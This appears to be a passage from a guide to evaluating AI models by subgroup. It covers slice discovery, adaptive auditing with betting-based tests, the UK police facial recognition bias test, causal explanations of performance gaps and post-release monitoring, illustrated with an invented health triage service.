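Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery, where a slice is a subgroup. Some methods search only recorded attributes. *CASPER* (2026) describes one, Slice Finder, which can either split the cases repeatedly with a decision tree or work through overlapping combinations of attributes and test each for significance. It can find a combination that nobody thought to check, but finding a subgroup defined by something unrecorded, such as a chest drain, requires a method that works from the cases themselves.

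The first step is to represent each case as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. A neural network produces the embedding, and the choice of network matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to its task. Clusters based on the tested model's own embeddings may therefore miss differences in how the images were taken, even if those differences cause errors.

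The algorithm then groups similar cases and calculates each group's error rate. Each group is only a list of cases, so someone has to work out what the cases have in common, by reading typical ones or by checking which recorded attributes are unusually frequent. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a person whether particular cases belong to a suspected group and using the answers to define the group more precisely.

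The last step is to test the group on fresh cases, because the search finds groups where the model scored low by chance as well as groups where it is really weak. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of message, and a team divides its test into 20 groups of 50. The model's accuracy on the worst group will be about 81% on average, just by chance. With 1,000 independent groups of 50, it will be about 74%. On new messages from either group, the model would again be right about 90% of the time.

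The multiple-comparison corrections used for planned subgroup tests help only if the team counts every group that the search tried. Testing the groups it found on fresh cases avoids the need for that count. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing and repairing models that writes down each hypothesis and its test before running the test. But unless the user sets aside separate cases, the system runs the test on the same cases that suggested the hypothesis, so the result can still reflect chance patterns in those cases.

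Suppose a search in the invented health service finds a cluster in which the model caught only 11 of 20 urgent messages (55%). Nurses read the messages and notice that most start with a routine request, such as a repeat prescription, and mention a worrying symptom in the last line. The service turns this pattern into a rule that a nurse can apply without seeing the model's answer, and collects 60 new urgent messages that fit it. The model catches 45 of them (75%), with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 84%. The weakness is real, since the whole interval is below the model's overall 90%, but it is probably smaller than it appeared in the cluster.

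### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried slice discovery on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich metadata. They trained a model on 80% of the images to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They then used a simplified version of a method from *Domino* (2022) to look for groups on which the model performed differently.

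The method combined each image's embedding from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on pictures and text, with the cardiomegaly model's prediction for that image. It did not use the correct answers. The researchers fitted 15 clusters to 22,263 validation images, then assigned each of 22,281 separate test images to a cluster and measured performance in each cluster.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy ranged from 61% to 90% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and camera angle. The detailed results put the best discovered group at 92%. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones. These are some of the discovered groups:

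| Group | What its images had in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, X-rays taken from behind | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| A9 | Positive predictions, women, tubes and other devices | 77% | 59% | 83% |
| A2 | Side views, otherwise unexplained | 83% | 36% | 93% |
| A0 | Men, high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% |
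| A7 | X-rays taken from behind, otherwise unexplained | 92% | 44% | 96% |
| All test images | | 87% | 47% | 94% |

Measuring the groups on separate images prevents inflation from chance, but the clustering used the model's predictions, which introduces another kind of selection. In group A5, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone. About 61% of those patients had one, so the model was right about 61% of the time. Any group made up of positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity, whatever else its members share. The result usefully shows that many of the model's positive predictions are wrong, but a simple table of right and wrong predictions would show the same thing.

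Much of the headline accuracy gap depends on the three groups marked by positive predictions. Excluding A5 alone, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%. Excluding all three, it ranges from 83% to 92%, which is narrower than the range for the recorded attributes. A5 was the only discovered group whose AUROC differed significantly from the rest.

To interpret the groups, Bissoto and colleagues checked which recorded attributes were more or less common inside each group than outside it. Camera angle and medical devices explained more than sex or ethnicity did. Some groups stayed unexplained. For example, groups A4 and A14 had similar profiles, but sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other.

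A profile is also only a hypothesis about why a group is weak. The researchers suggest that doctors could review patients who fit A0's profile, men with a high body mass index, instead of relying on the model. But the model's sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as for all patients. A hospital would need to test men with a high body mass index as a group before concluding that the model misses 90% of their enlarged hearts.

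In one of several other tests of the method, the researchers added a bright vertical line, a hospital tag or both to copies of the X-rays, mostly those of patients with an enlarged heart, so that the model would learn to rely on the marks. Without any information about the marks, the method separated the four possible combinations and revealed the differences in accuracy between them. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had designed the marks to have a large effect.

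They also retrained the model on A10 to see whether doing better there would help patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain of this size could be due to chance.

Replacing CLIP with a network trained on biomedical data produced gaps of similar size but partly different groups. Four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none with CLIP. Both networks produced a weak group with pacemakers, which makes that finding more credible than one that appears with only one network.

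### Weak areas of language models

For language models, the equivalent of a slice is usually a skill or topic. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific skills. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes several ways to divide them, without seeing how the tested models answered. *TIDE* then picks the division that makes each model's results most consistent within the new groups and the differences between models largest, with a penalty for very uneven groups.

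The researchers took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built the trees on half of them and checked the weak groups on the other half. Across five models, accuracy in the weak groups was 1.4 to 37.9 points below the model's overall score on the held-out questions. Ranking the weak groups by accuracy also gave a similar order in both halves, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 1.00. However, a high correlation is weak evidence when there are few groups. With four groups, a correlation of at least 0.80 would occur by chance one time in six.

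A further experiment shows why both checks are needed. When the researchers picked the divisions at random from the language model's proposals, the groups were almost as stable, with a rank correlation of 0.93 instead of 0.94. But the weak groups were only 1.5 points below the overall score, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

The paper's most striking comparisons call for more caution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, scored within a point of each other on one benchmark, but 61.9% and 81.0% respectively on questions about anatomical structure. Those percentages match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21. If the group had 21 questions, the gap is four questions, and a difference that large would often occur by chance even in a group chosen beforehand. Chance is a more likely explanation here because this gap was the largest of several.

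Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so held-out questions can confirm the weak groups a method finds but cannot show how many it missed. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore invented test results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses they chose. Their method, which also builds a tree of skills, recovered those weaknesses more accurately than two older methods in most comparisons.

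They also found an apparent weakness that came from the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low for one group of sensitive requests. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

### Choosing each case from earlier results

All these methods search a fixed set of cases. Testers can also use early results to decide what to try next. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system that writes new questions with checkable answers. The system alternates between exploring new topics and varying questions that have already produced errors.

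The system and two earlier search methods started from the same exam benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% of the system's questions incorrectly, compared with 67% and 46% for the earlier methods. These figures measure how well each method finds hard questions, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

Ordinary significance tests do not work here either, because they assume the testers fixed the sampling and the stopping point in advance. If testers recalculate a p-value after every case and can continue indefinitely, they will eventually get a significant result even from a model with nothing wrong with it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that lets testers choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time.

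It involves two hypotheses. The first is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets the target. If $V(S)$ is the model's score on subgroup $S$, $q$ is the target and $\varepsilon$ is the minimum share of cases, this means

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with a share of at least } \varepsilon$$

The second hypothesis is that by case number $m$, the auditor's budget, this auditor will have settled on subgroups that score below the target $q$. The model fails if there is enough evidence against the first hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if there is enough against the second. An audit can also end without enough evidence against either.

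### Betting against the model

The test of the first hypothesis works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will get it wrong. The stake after $t$ cases is

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}$$

Here $Y_k$ is the result of case $k$, right or wrong, and $p(Y_k; q)$ is the chance of that result if the model is right with probability $q$. The auditor chooses $\delta$, how far below the target the suspected failure is.

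Suppose the invented service requires a sensitivity of 75% and the auditor suspects that it is 50% in some subgroup. A missed urgent message then multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.25, or 2. A caught one multiplies it by 0.50/0.75, or two-thirds. One audit might go like this:

| Urgent message | Subgroup the auditor picked | Result | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written by a carer | Missed | 2.0 |
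| 2 | Written by a carer | Caught | 1.3 |
| 3 | Symptom in the last line | Missed | 2.7 |
| 4 | Symptom in the last line | Missed | 5.3 |
| 5 | Symptom in the last line | Caught | 3.6 |
| 6 | Symptom in the last line | Missed | 7.1 |
| 7 | Symptom in the last line | Missed | 14.2 |
| 8 | Symptom in the last line | Missed | 28.4 |

The auditor can stop after the eighth message and report a failure, because the stake has passed 20. If the model's sensitivity were exactly 75% in the chosen subgroup, the average multiplier would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 1, so the auditor would expect to break even. If the sensitivity were higher, the auditor would expect to lose. Under the first hypothesis, the auditor can't expect to gain in any subgroup, so switching from carers to last-line symptoms gives no unfair advantage. Someone who starts with 1 and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance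 of ever reaching 20. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however long the audit lasts.

The guarantee requires the auditor to choose the subgroup before seeing the result, and to draw the case at random from a subgroup of at least the minimum size. An auditor who instead writes the most confusing message they can think of breaks the second condition. Zhou and colleagues note that when auditors have to generate their own cases, a failure they find may belong to a subgroup smaller than the minimum size.

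Smaller failures take longer to detect. If the true sensitivity in the chosen subgroup is 50%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 21 messages, compared with about 88 if it is 60%. At 65%, the stake tends to shrink even though the model is below its target, because the auditor bet on a much worse failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore also propose a version that estimates the failure rate as it goes. It spreads the stake over many possible starting points, so that losses made while the auditor is still learning where to look matter less.

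The test of the second hypothesis reverses the bets and starts only at case $m$. The researchers prove that no valid test of this hypothesis can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find a failure. If the hypothetical auditor now bets that sensitivity is 90% instead of 75%, each caught message multiplies a new stake by 1.2 and each missed one multiplies it by 0.4. The auditor would need 17 caught messages in a row for the stake to exceed 20 and the audit to be declared passed.

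### When a passed audit means something

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated a model's right and wrong answers, with a target accuracy of 85% and a weakness in chemistry of varying severity. An automated auditor that used each answer to choose where to look next detected the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. It did best with the version that estimates the failure rate and spreads the stake.

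According to the abstract, audits can reach a conclusion with "as few as 20 observations". The fastest audits in this experiment took 15 to 25 observations, and in those audits the auditor already knew where the weakness was. An auditor that has to find the weakness first will usually need more.

They also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the target of 83%. The learning auditor was not given the system's accuracy in each category, but it gradually concentrated on the weak ones.

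In the simulated experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed a model that had a serious weakness. These passes were statistically valid because the second hypothesis concerns a particular auditor, and those auditors were unlikely to find the weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out a failing subgroup above the minimum size only if the auditor is certain to find any such subgroup eventually, and only as the budget grows without limit. A real audit has a limited budget, so even a strong auditor's pass is only evidence that there is no such subgroup.

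A team can get some idea of how good its auditor is by planting a fault. The invented service could make a copy of the model that ignores the last line of every message, and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the change finds it. Researchers test slice discovery in a similar way. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores each method by taking the ten cases most typical of a group it found and counting how many belong to a weak group the researchers already knew about. If an auditor misses planted faults, a pass from it is little evidence that a model works well, and even an auditor that finds them may miss a subtler natural fault.

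If the service's own audit passes, the service should write "no weak subgroup found by this search" in its coverage record, along with the target, the minimum subgroup size, the budget, and which planted faults the auditor found and which it missed.

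## Interpreting a difference between subgroups

A performance gap between two subgroups may come from the model, the difficulty of the cases, the labels or how cases entered the test. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a significance test does not show which one is responsible. A test of facial recognition software used by British police shows how much a finding can depend on how testers set up and score a comparison.

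### The test of the police software

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detained someone. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software scores how closely each photograph resembles it. The software then returns the photographs that score above a match threshold as possible matches.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a test commissioned by the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing. The 401 participants were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. The testers added one photograph of each participant to a reference database of about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people. Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up about a sixth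 of the custody images.

The testers then searched for the participants using other pictures of them, including selfies and outdoor snapshots. In 3,513 searches, the database contained the participant's photograph, and the software was supposed to find it. In another 3,914, the testers excluded that photograph, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

| Group | People | False positives at 0.8 | Correct identifications at 0.8 | Correct identifications at 0.9 |
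|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Everyone | 401 | 2.7% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives in any group.

The total includes 24 people recorded as "Mixed and Other", whose results were not reported separately. The laboratory reported on the three ethnic groups that are largest in the population and in arrest records. Even if none of the 24 had a false positive, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate for this group would be about 12%. In a coverage record, the group's status would be "too few cases".

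### How the threshold and the metric change the finding

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the groups could show almost no difference on this measure. But the software would also return false matches in every search for someone who was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the groups were equal on false positives but clearly unequal on correct identifications. A tester could have reported either equality or a large gap, depending on the metric and threshold they chose.

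The group with the worst result also depends on the threshold and the type of error. Black women had the most false positives at a threshold of 0.8. Black men had very few at that threshold but had the lowest rate of correct identifications at 0.9. These errors harm different people, since a false positive can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, while a missed identification can let an offender avoid being found.

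The gap in false positives between Black and White women also changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | Undefined | 1.2 points |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | About 99 | 9.8 points |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 | 35.3 points |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 4.8 | 56.7 points |

When the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the ratio shrinks to a twentieth of its size and the difference becomes almost six times larger. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women "at certain settings". That is accurate, but the ratio is very imprecise. The standard error for White women is as large as their rate, as happens when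 all of a group's false positives come from one person. One more White woman with a false positive could have halved the ratio, while the 9.8-point difference is much more stable.

### What the test held equal

Each participant supplied about ten pictures, so the roughly 590 searches for Black women are not independent. The laboratory's standard error for the false positive rate among Black women is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what independent searches would give, so the laboratory seems to have allowed for repeated pictures of the same person. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 15%, but all of it is far above the rate for White women.

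Repeated searches of the same people also weaken the evidence from finding no false positives at 0.9. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.08%. Based on the number of people instead of searches, the upper limit on the share who would get a false positive is 0.7% for all participants and 5% for Black women.

The test design rules out some explanations for the gap. The laboratory measured false positives only in searches with no true match, so the gap cannot come from one group being in the database more often. It also used about the same number of reference images from each group, so Black women did not have more chances of a false match with other Black women.

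Age is a more plausible explanation, but it cannot account for most of the gap. False positives were rare among people aged 42 and over (0.1%) and ranged from 2.2% to 5.2% in the younger age bands, so the White participants would have had a lower rate if they were older. But only about 100 of the 401 participants were 42 or over. Even if all of them were White, at least 68 White participants were younger, and those 68 had a false positive rate of at most about 0.1%, well below the rates for the younger bands.

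The equal numbers that make the comparison fair also make it unlike real police work. The laboratory recalculated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.7, if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches, equal numbers searched for | Share of top false matches, searches in proportion to arrests |
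|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

With this mix, White men replace Black women as the largest group among the false matches, and the share of searches that return a false match falls from 34% to 13%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of which group appears most often among the false matches, but the bias is still visible. Black women's share of the false matches is nine times their share of the arrests, while White men's share of the false matches is less than half their share of the arrests.

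This calculation changes only the people searched for and leaves the reference database balanced. If the real database resembled the arrest figures, it would have nearly 70 times as many pictures of White men as of Black women. White men would then have many more chances of a false match, which would probably narrow the relative gap. The real database is also more than 100 times as large as the one in the test, so false positives would probably be more common at any threshold, and some may well occur at 0.9.

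Picture quality also differs, because the participants' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with stills from security cameras or doorbells. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* describes an official Scottish review that found a "sizeable portion" of images collected from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic facial recognition. The test is good evidence that the software performs differently across groups under equal conditions, but it does not measure error rates in actual use.

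### The threshold decision and its reversal

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to return false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The order ended the next month, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

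That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's clear pictures, raising the threshold from none to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct identifications by only about 8 percentage points. If the higher police threshold was no stricter than 0.9, either most of the lost matches were false or correct matches score much lower with real police pictures. The police could find out which by checking what share of the possible matches scoring between the two thresholds was later confirmed by officers, and whether that share differed between groups.

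The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which accompanied the laboratory's report that December, says that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check them by eye. It reports a correct identification rate of over 99% at the setting police use, and acknowledges more false matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

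The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists what that setting was. In the laboratory's results, correct identifications reach 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women returned a false match. If the police setting is in that range, the circumstances in which Black women are falsely matched are not very limited.

The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. It said the algorithm could run at settings with no significant variation between groups, which suggests that the gap is not an unavoidable result of how different faces appear in photographs. But "no significant variation" is a weak standard, especially in a small test. The National Physical Laboratory lists it as one of three ways a system can be equitable. The other two are that the groups' results do not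 differ at all and that the difference has no consequence for the people affected.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called the delay "disappointing". By November 2025, police forces had told the NPCC of no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

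Scrutiny increased in 2026. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, a different system, over possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator called on police forces in August to follow its recommendations. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026), the Home Office promises a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

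The police inspectorate also published its findings that month. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied too heavily on matches without enough checks. This weakens the Home Office's main reassurance, human review, which protects people only if officers do it properly. Police also failed to record some searches, which makes it harder to find out whether the errors that got past review affected some groups more than others. The search figures end in March 2026, so they do not show whether the police have since switched to the replacement.

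### Why the best possible model can score unequally

The laboratory could give every group the same photographic conditions, but most subgroup tests use whatever cases arrive, so one group's cases may be harder than another's.

The best model that anyone could build from the available information would give each case its true chance of being positive, so 5% of the cases it scores at 5% would be positive. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this model will generally perform differently across groups, and that more training data will not close the gap.

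Suppose the invented health service receives three kinds of message: worrying, vague and routine. Half of the worrying messages are urgent, compared with 5% of the vague ones and none of the routine ones. These shares are the same in English and Vietnamese, and nothing else in the text helps to predict urgency. The best possible model therefore scores worrying messages at 50%, vague ones at 5% and routine ones at 0%. The service flags every message that scores at least 10%, so it flags all the worrying messages and no others.

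| Kind of message | English messages | Urgent | Vietnamese messages | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying (flagged) | 180 | 90 | 160 | 80 |
| Vague (not flagged) | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| Routine (not flagged) | 620 | 0 | 440 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 90% in English and 80% in Vietnamese, even though the model handles each kind of message the same way in both languages. The gap exists only because Vietnamese speakers send twice as many vague messages.

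Equal scores can also hide a real fault. Suppose that all 100 urgent Vietnamese messages were worrying, and that the model missed 10 of them because it misread some Vietnamese words. Sensitivity would be 90% in both languages, but the model would catch every worrying English message and only nine in ten of the urgent worrying Vietnamese ones.

### Four causal patterns

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which gaps to expect. Arrows between a model's inputs and the labels run from cause to effect. The researchers do not treat race or sex itself as a direct cause, so they use a two-headed arrow to connect the group to the inputs, the labels or both. This arrow represents something unmeasured that differs between groups, such as access to a doctor.

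Whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs depends on the task, and sometimes on how a team defines its labels. If the hypothetical service's label is a nurse's judgement after reading a message, the message helps to cause the label. If the label is the illness that doctors later diagnose, the illness caused the message.

| Pattern | What differs between groups | Example from the invented service | What explains a gap in scores |
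|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs cause labels) | The mix of inputs | One group sends more vague messages | The inputs |
| Outcome shift (inputs cause labels) | The chance that the same input is positive | Nurses also see patients' records, and one group has more serious conditions | Neither inputs nor labels alone |
| Label shift (labels cause inputs) | How common positive cases are | One group writes only when seriously ill | The labels |
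| Presentation shift (labels cause inputs) | What positive cases look like | One group describes chest pain as indigestion | Neither inputs nor labels alone |

Real data can combine these patterns. None of them guarantees equal performance on every metric, even for the best model. Label shift comes closest, because a model that does not use group membership will then have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. Its precision will still vary with how common positive cases are.

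Under outcome shift and presentation shift, a single rule for everyone is not the best rule for every group. The model may need the group as an input, or the factors that explain the difference, such as the conditions in a patient's record.

The researchers looked for these patterns in US census data, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the models predicted income than when they predicted insurance. For insurance, giving the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the other recorded characteristics and insurance coverage differed between groups.

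### Labels and selection that mislead every test

All of this assumes that the labels are right and that the test cases represent the people the model will serve. If either assumption fails, the data may contain no sign of the problem.

Suppose the nurses work from a rough translation of the Vietnamese messages and label only 5 of the 20 vague urgent messages as urgent. The test then has 85 Vietnamese messages labelled urgent, of which the model caught 80. Its measured sensitivity in Vietnamese is 94%, higher than the 90% in English, but its true sensitivity is 80%.

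Other checks would also mislead the service. Only about 1% of the vague Vietnamese messages would have an urgent label, compared with 5% of the English ones, so the model would seem to overestimate the risk in Vietnamese. Lowering the Vietnamese scores to correct this apparent error would make the service more dangerous for the patients it already fails.

Selection can hide a gap in a similar way. Suppose the labels are accurate, but the service can label a message only if the patient later sees one of its doctors. If 10 of the 20 Vietnamese speakers whose urgent messages the model missed go to a hospital elsewhere, their messages drop out of the test. Measured sensitivity becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the gap with English almost disappears.

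How much harm selection does depends on whether it is related to the group, the inputs or the label. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if selection depends only on the group or only on the inputs, the best model for each group still gives correct scores in use. A service can therefore oversample Vietnamese messages without making the scores wrong. If selection depends only on the label, for example because the team kept every urgent message and a tenth of the rest, the scores will be wrong, but a given score will still mean the same thing in each group. If selection depends on the label together with the group or the inputs, the same score can mean different things in different groups, and correcting this requires knowing how the selection worked.

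### Checking the explanation

It makes sense to audit the labels first, since every other check relies on them. A nurse who speaks Vietnamese could relabel a random sample of the original messages, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the model's output or the first label. The service should do the same for English to compare the rates of labelling errors.

Finding cases missing from the test requires records from outside it. The service could count how many messages in each language it received, transcribed, labelled and kept, then look for a stage where more messages were lost in one language than in the other. Hospital admission records might reveal urgent cases that dropped out.

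The team can then compare subgroups on cases that are otherwise similar. The most direct way is to change only the attribute in question, as the researchers in India did when they put the same medical prompts into two scripts. This works less well for comparing languages, because translated messages may not resemble what speakers of a language actually write.

Reweighting uses the real messages instead. Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population so that its mix of cases matches a subgroup's, then compare the weighted score with the subgroup's own. A simpler version for the invented service compares the two languages directly. If $v_k$ is the share of urgent Vietnamese messages that are of kind $k$, and $e_k$ is the model's sensitivity to that kind in English, the reweighted English sensitivity is

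$$E^* = \sum_k v_k e_k$$

In the example, 80% of urgent Vietnamese messages are worrying and 20% are vague, so $E^*$ is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0%, or 80%. This equals the model's sensitivity in Vietnamese, so the mix of messages accounts for the whole gap. If the model had caught only 72 of the 80 urgent worrying messages in Vietnamese, its sensitivity in Vietnamese would be 72% and the gap would be 18 points. The mix would account for 10 of those points, and the other 8 would need another explanation.

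A gap that disappears after reweighting may still reflect a flaw in the model. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the method cannot distinguish the best possible model from a bad one that applies the same rule to everyone. If the developers trained the invented model on too few vague messages, it might handle them poorly in both languages. An evaluator using reweighting would then attribute the gap to the mix of messages, even though better training could have reduced it.

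The choice of what to hold equal matters just as much. If the software that transcribes phone calls garbles Vietnamese and makes clear messages vague, comparing only equally vague messages hides the fault that caused the gap. The service also cannot hold everything equal, because no English message has the same text as a Vietnamese one. When the inputs reveal the group this clearly, differences in the inputs will seem to explain any gap. The service would have to use a broader description that applies to both languages, such as a bilingual nurse's rating of how specific each message is.

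The team can also check whether a given score means the same thing in each group. If, among messages given a 5% chance of being urgent, 5% of the English ones are urgent but 15% of the Vietnamese ones are, the model is underestimating the risk in Vietnamese. A poorly fitted model can pass this check and still have serious problems.

### When case mix explains a gap that still does harm

Even if the mix of messages explains the whole gap, the invented service still misses 20 of every 100 urgent messages in Vietnamese and 10 of every 100 in English. In that case, a better model of the same text would not help, but the wait would be no safer for the people whose urgent messages were missed. Pfohl and colleagues make the related point that fairness depends on what happens to people when someone uses a model, and that even an accurate model can make disparities worse.

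The app could also ask a follow-up question whenever a message is vague, which would give the model more information. Alternatively, the service could lower the threshold to 5% and flag vague messages in both languages. In the example, lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity to 100% in each language and close the gap. For every 2,000 messages, half in each language, staff would have to prioritize another 600, of which 30 would be urgent.

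## Detecting degradation after release

Suppose the invented health service has fixed the problems its tests revealed and now uses the model for every language. The model flags 92% of the 1,000 urgent messages that arrive each month. Vietnamese speakers over 65, a growing group, send 30 of these messages, and the model flags 27 (90%). Then new software starts transcribing the phone calls, and the model's sensitivity for this group falls to 60%.

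### Why an overall monitor misses the decline

The group sends 3% of the urgent messages, so a 30-point fall lowers overall sensitivity by only 0.03 × 30, or 0.9 points. The service misses about 89 urgent messages a month instead of 80. But the monthly figure also varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000}} = 0.86\text{ points}$$

so the decline looks like a slightly bad month. Within the group, the standard error at 90% sensitivity is 5.5 points, and the fall is more than five times as large.

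Suppose the service sets an alarm for any month in which the model misses at least 8 of the group's 30 urgent messages. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound in fewer than 1% of months. After the decline, it has a 96% chance of sounding in the first month. An alarm on overall sensitivity with the same rate of false alarms has about a 10% chance of sounding each month, so it would take ten months on average to detect the decline. By then the model would have missed about 90 more of the group's urgent messages because of the decline. If sensitivity for everyone else rose by one point, overall sensitivity would rise even though the group's had fallen.

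Averaging over time hides declines too. After eleven months at 90% and one at 60%, the group's average since release is still 87.5%. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a way to monitor risk scores using running totals and recommends restarting the totals each month or quarter to follow recent changes.

The group's alarm needs labels for those 30 urgent messages, and nobody knows in advance which messages are urgent. So a nurse who reads Vietnamese has to label all of the roughly 300 messages the group sends each month, including those the model did not flag.

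### Baselines and tolerated decline

Few medical products come with a plan for this work. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found one for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. They propose two tests. If $M_0$ is the model's score before release and $M_1$ its score now, the first test looks for a decline larger than a tolerated amount $\tau$, and the second for a score below a fixed minimum:

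$$M_0 - M_1 > \tau \qquad\qquad M_1 < M_{\min}$$

The service needs both a tolerance for how far a group's score can fall from its baseline and a minimum score. With a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum of 75%, a fall from 90% to 80% breaks only the first rule, and a fall from 77% to 74% breaks only the second. The baseline should stay fixed. If the service compared each quarter with the one before, a group could lose 4 points every quarter and fall from 90% to 74% in a year without ever exceeding the tolerance.

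Dolin and colleagues suggest that the first test can demonstrate sustained performance. But their version assumes that the model is performing acceptably unless the data show otherwise, so a small group will usually pass. Suppose the model flagged 54 of a group's 60 urgent messages at baseline. If it now flags 18 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 11 to 49 percentage points, entirely above the tolerance. If it flags 24 of 30, the interval runs from a 6-point improvement to a 26-point decline. The test would not raise an alarm in the second case, but the result should be recorded as "too few cases".

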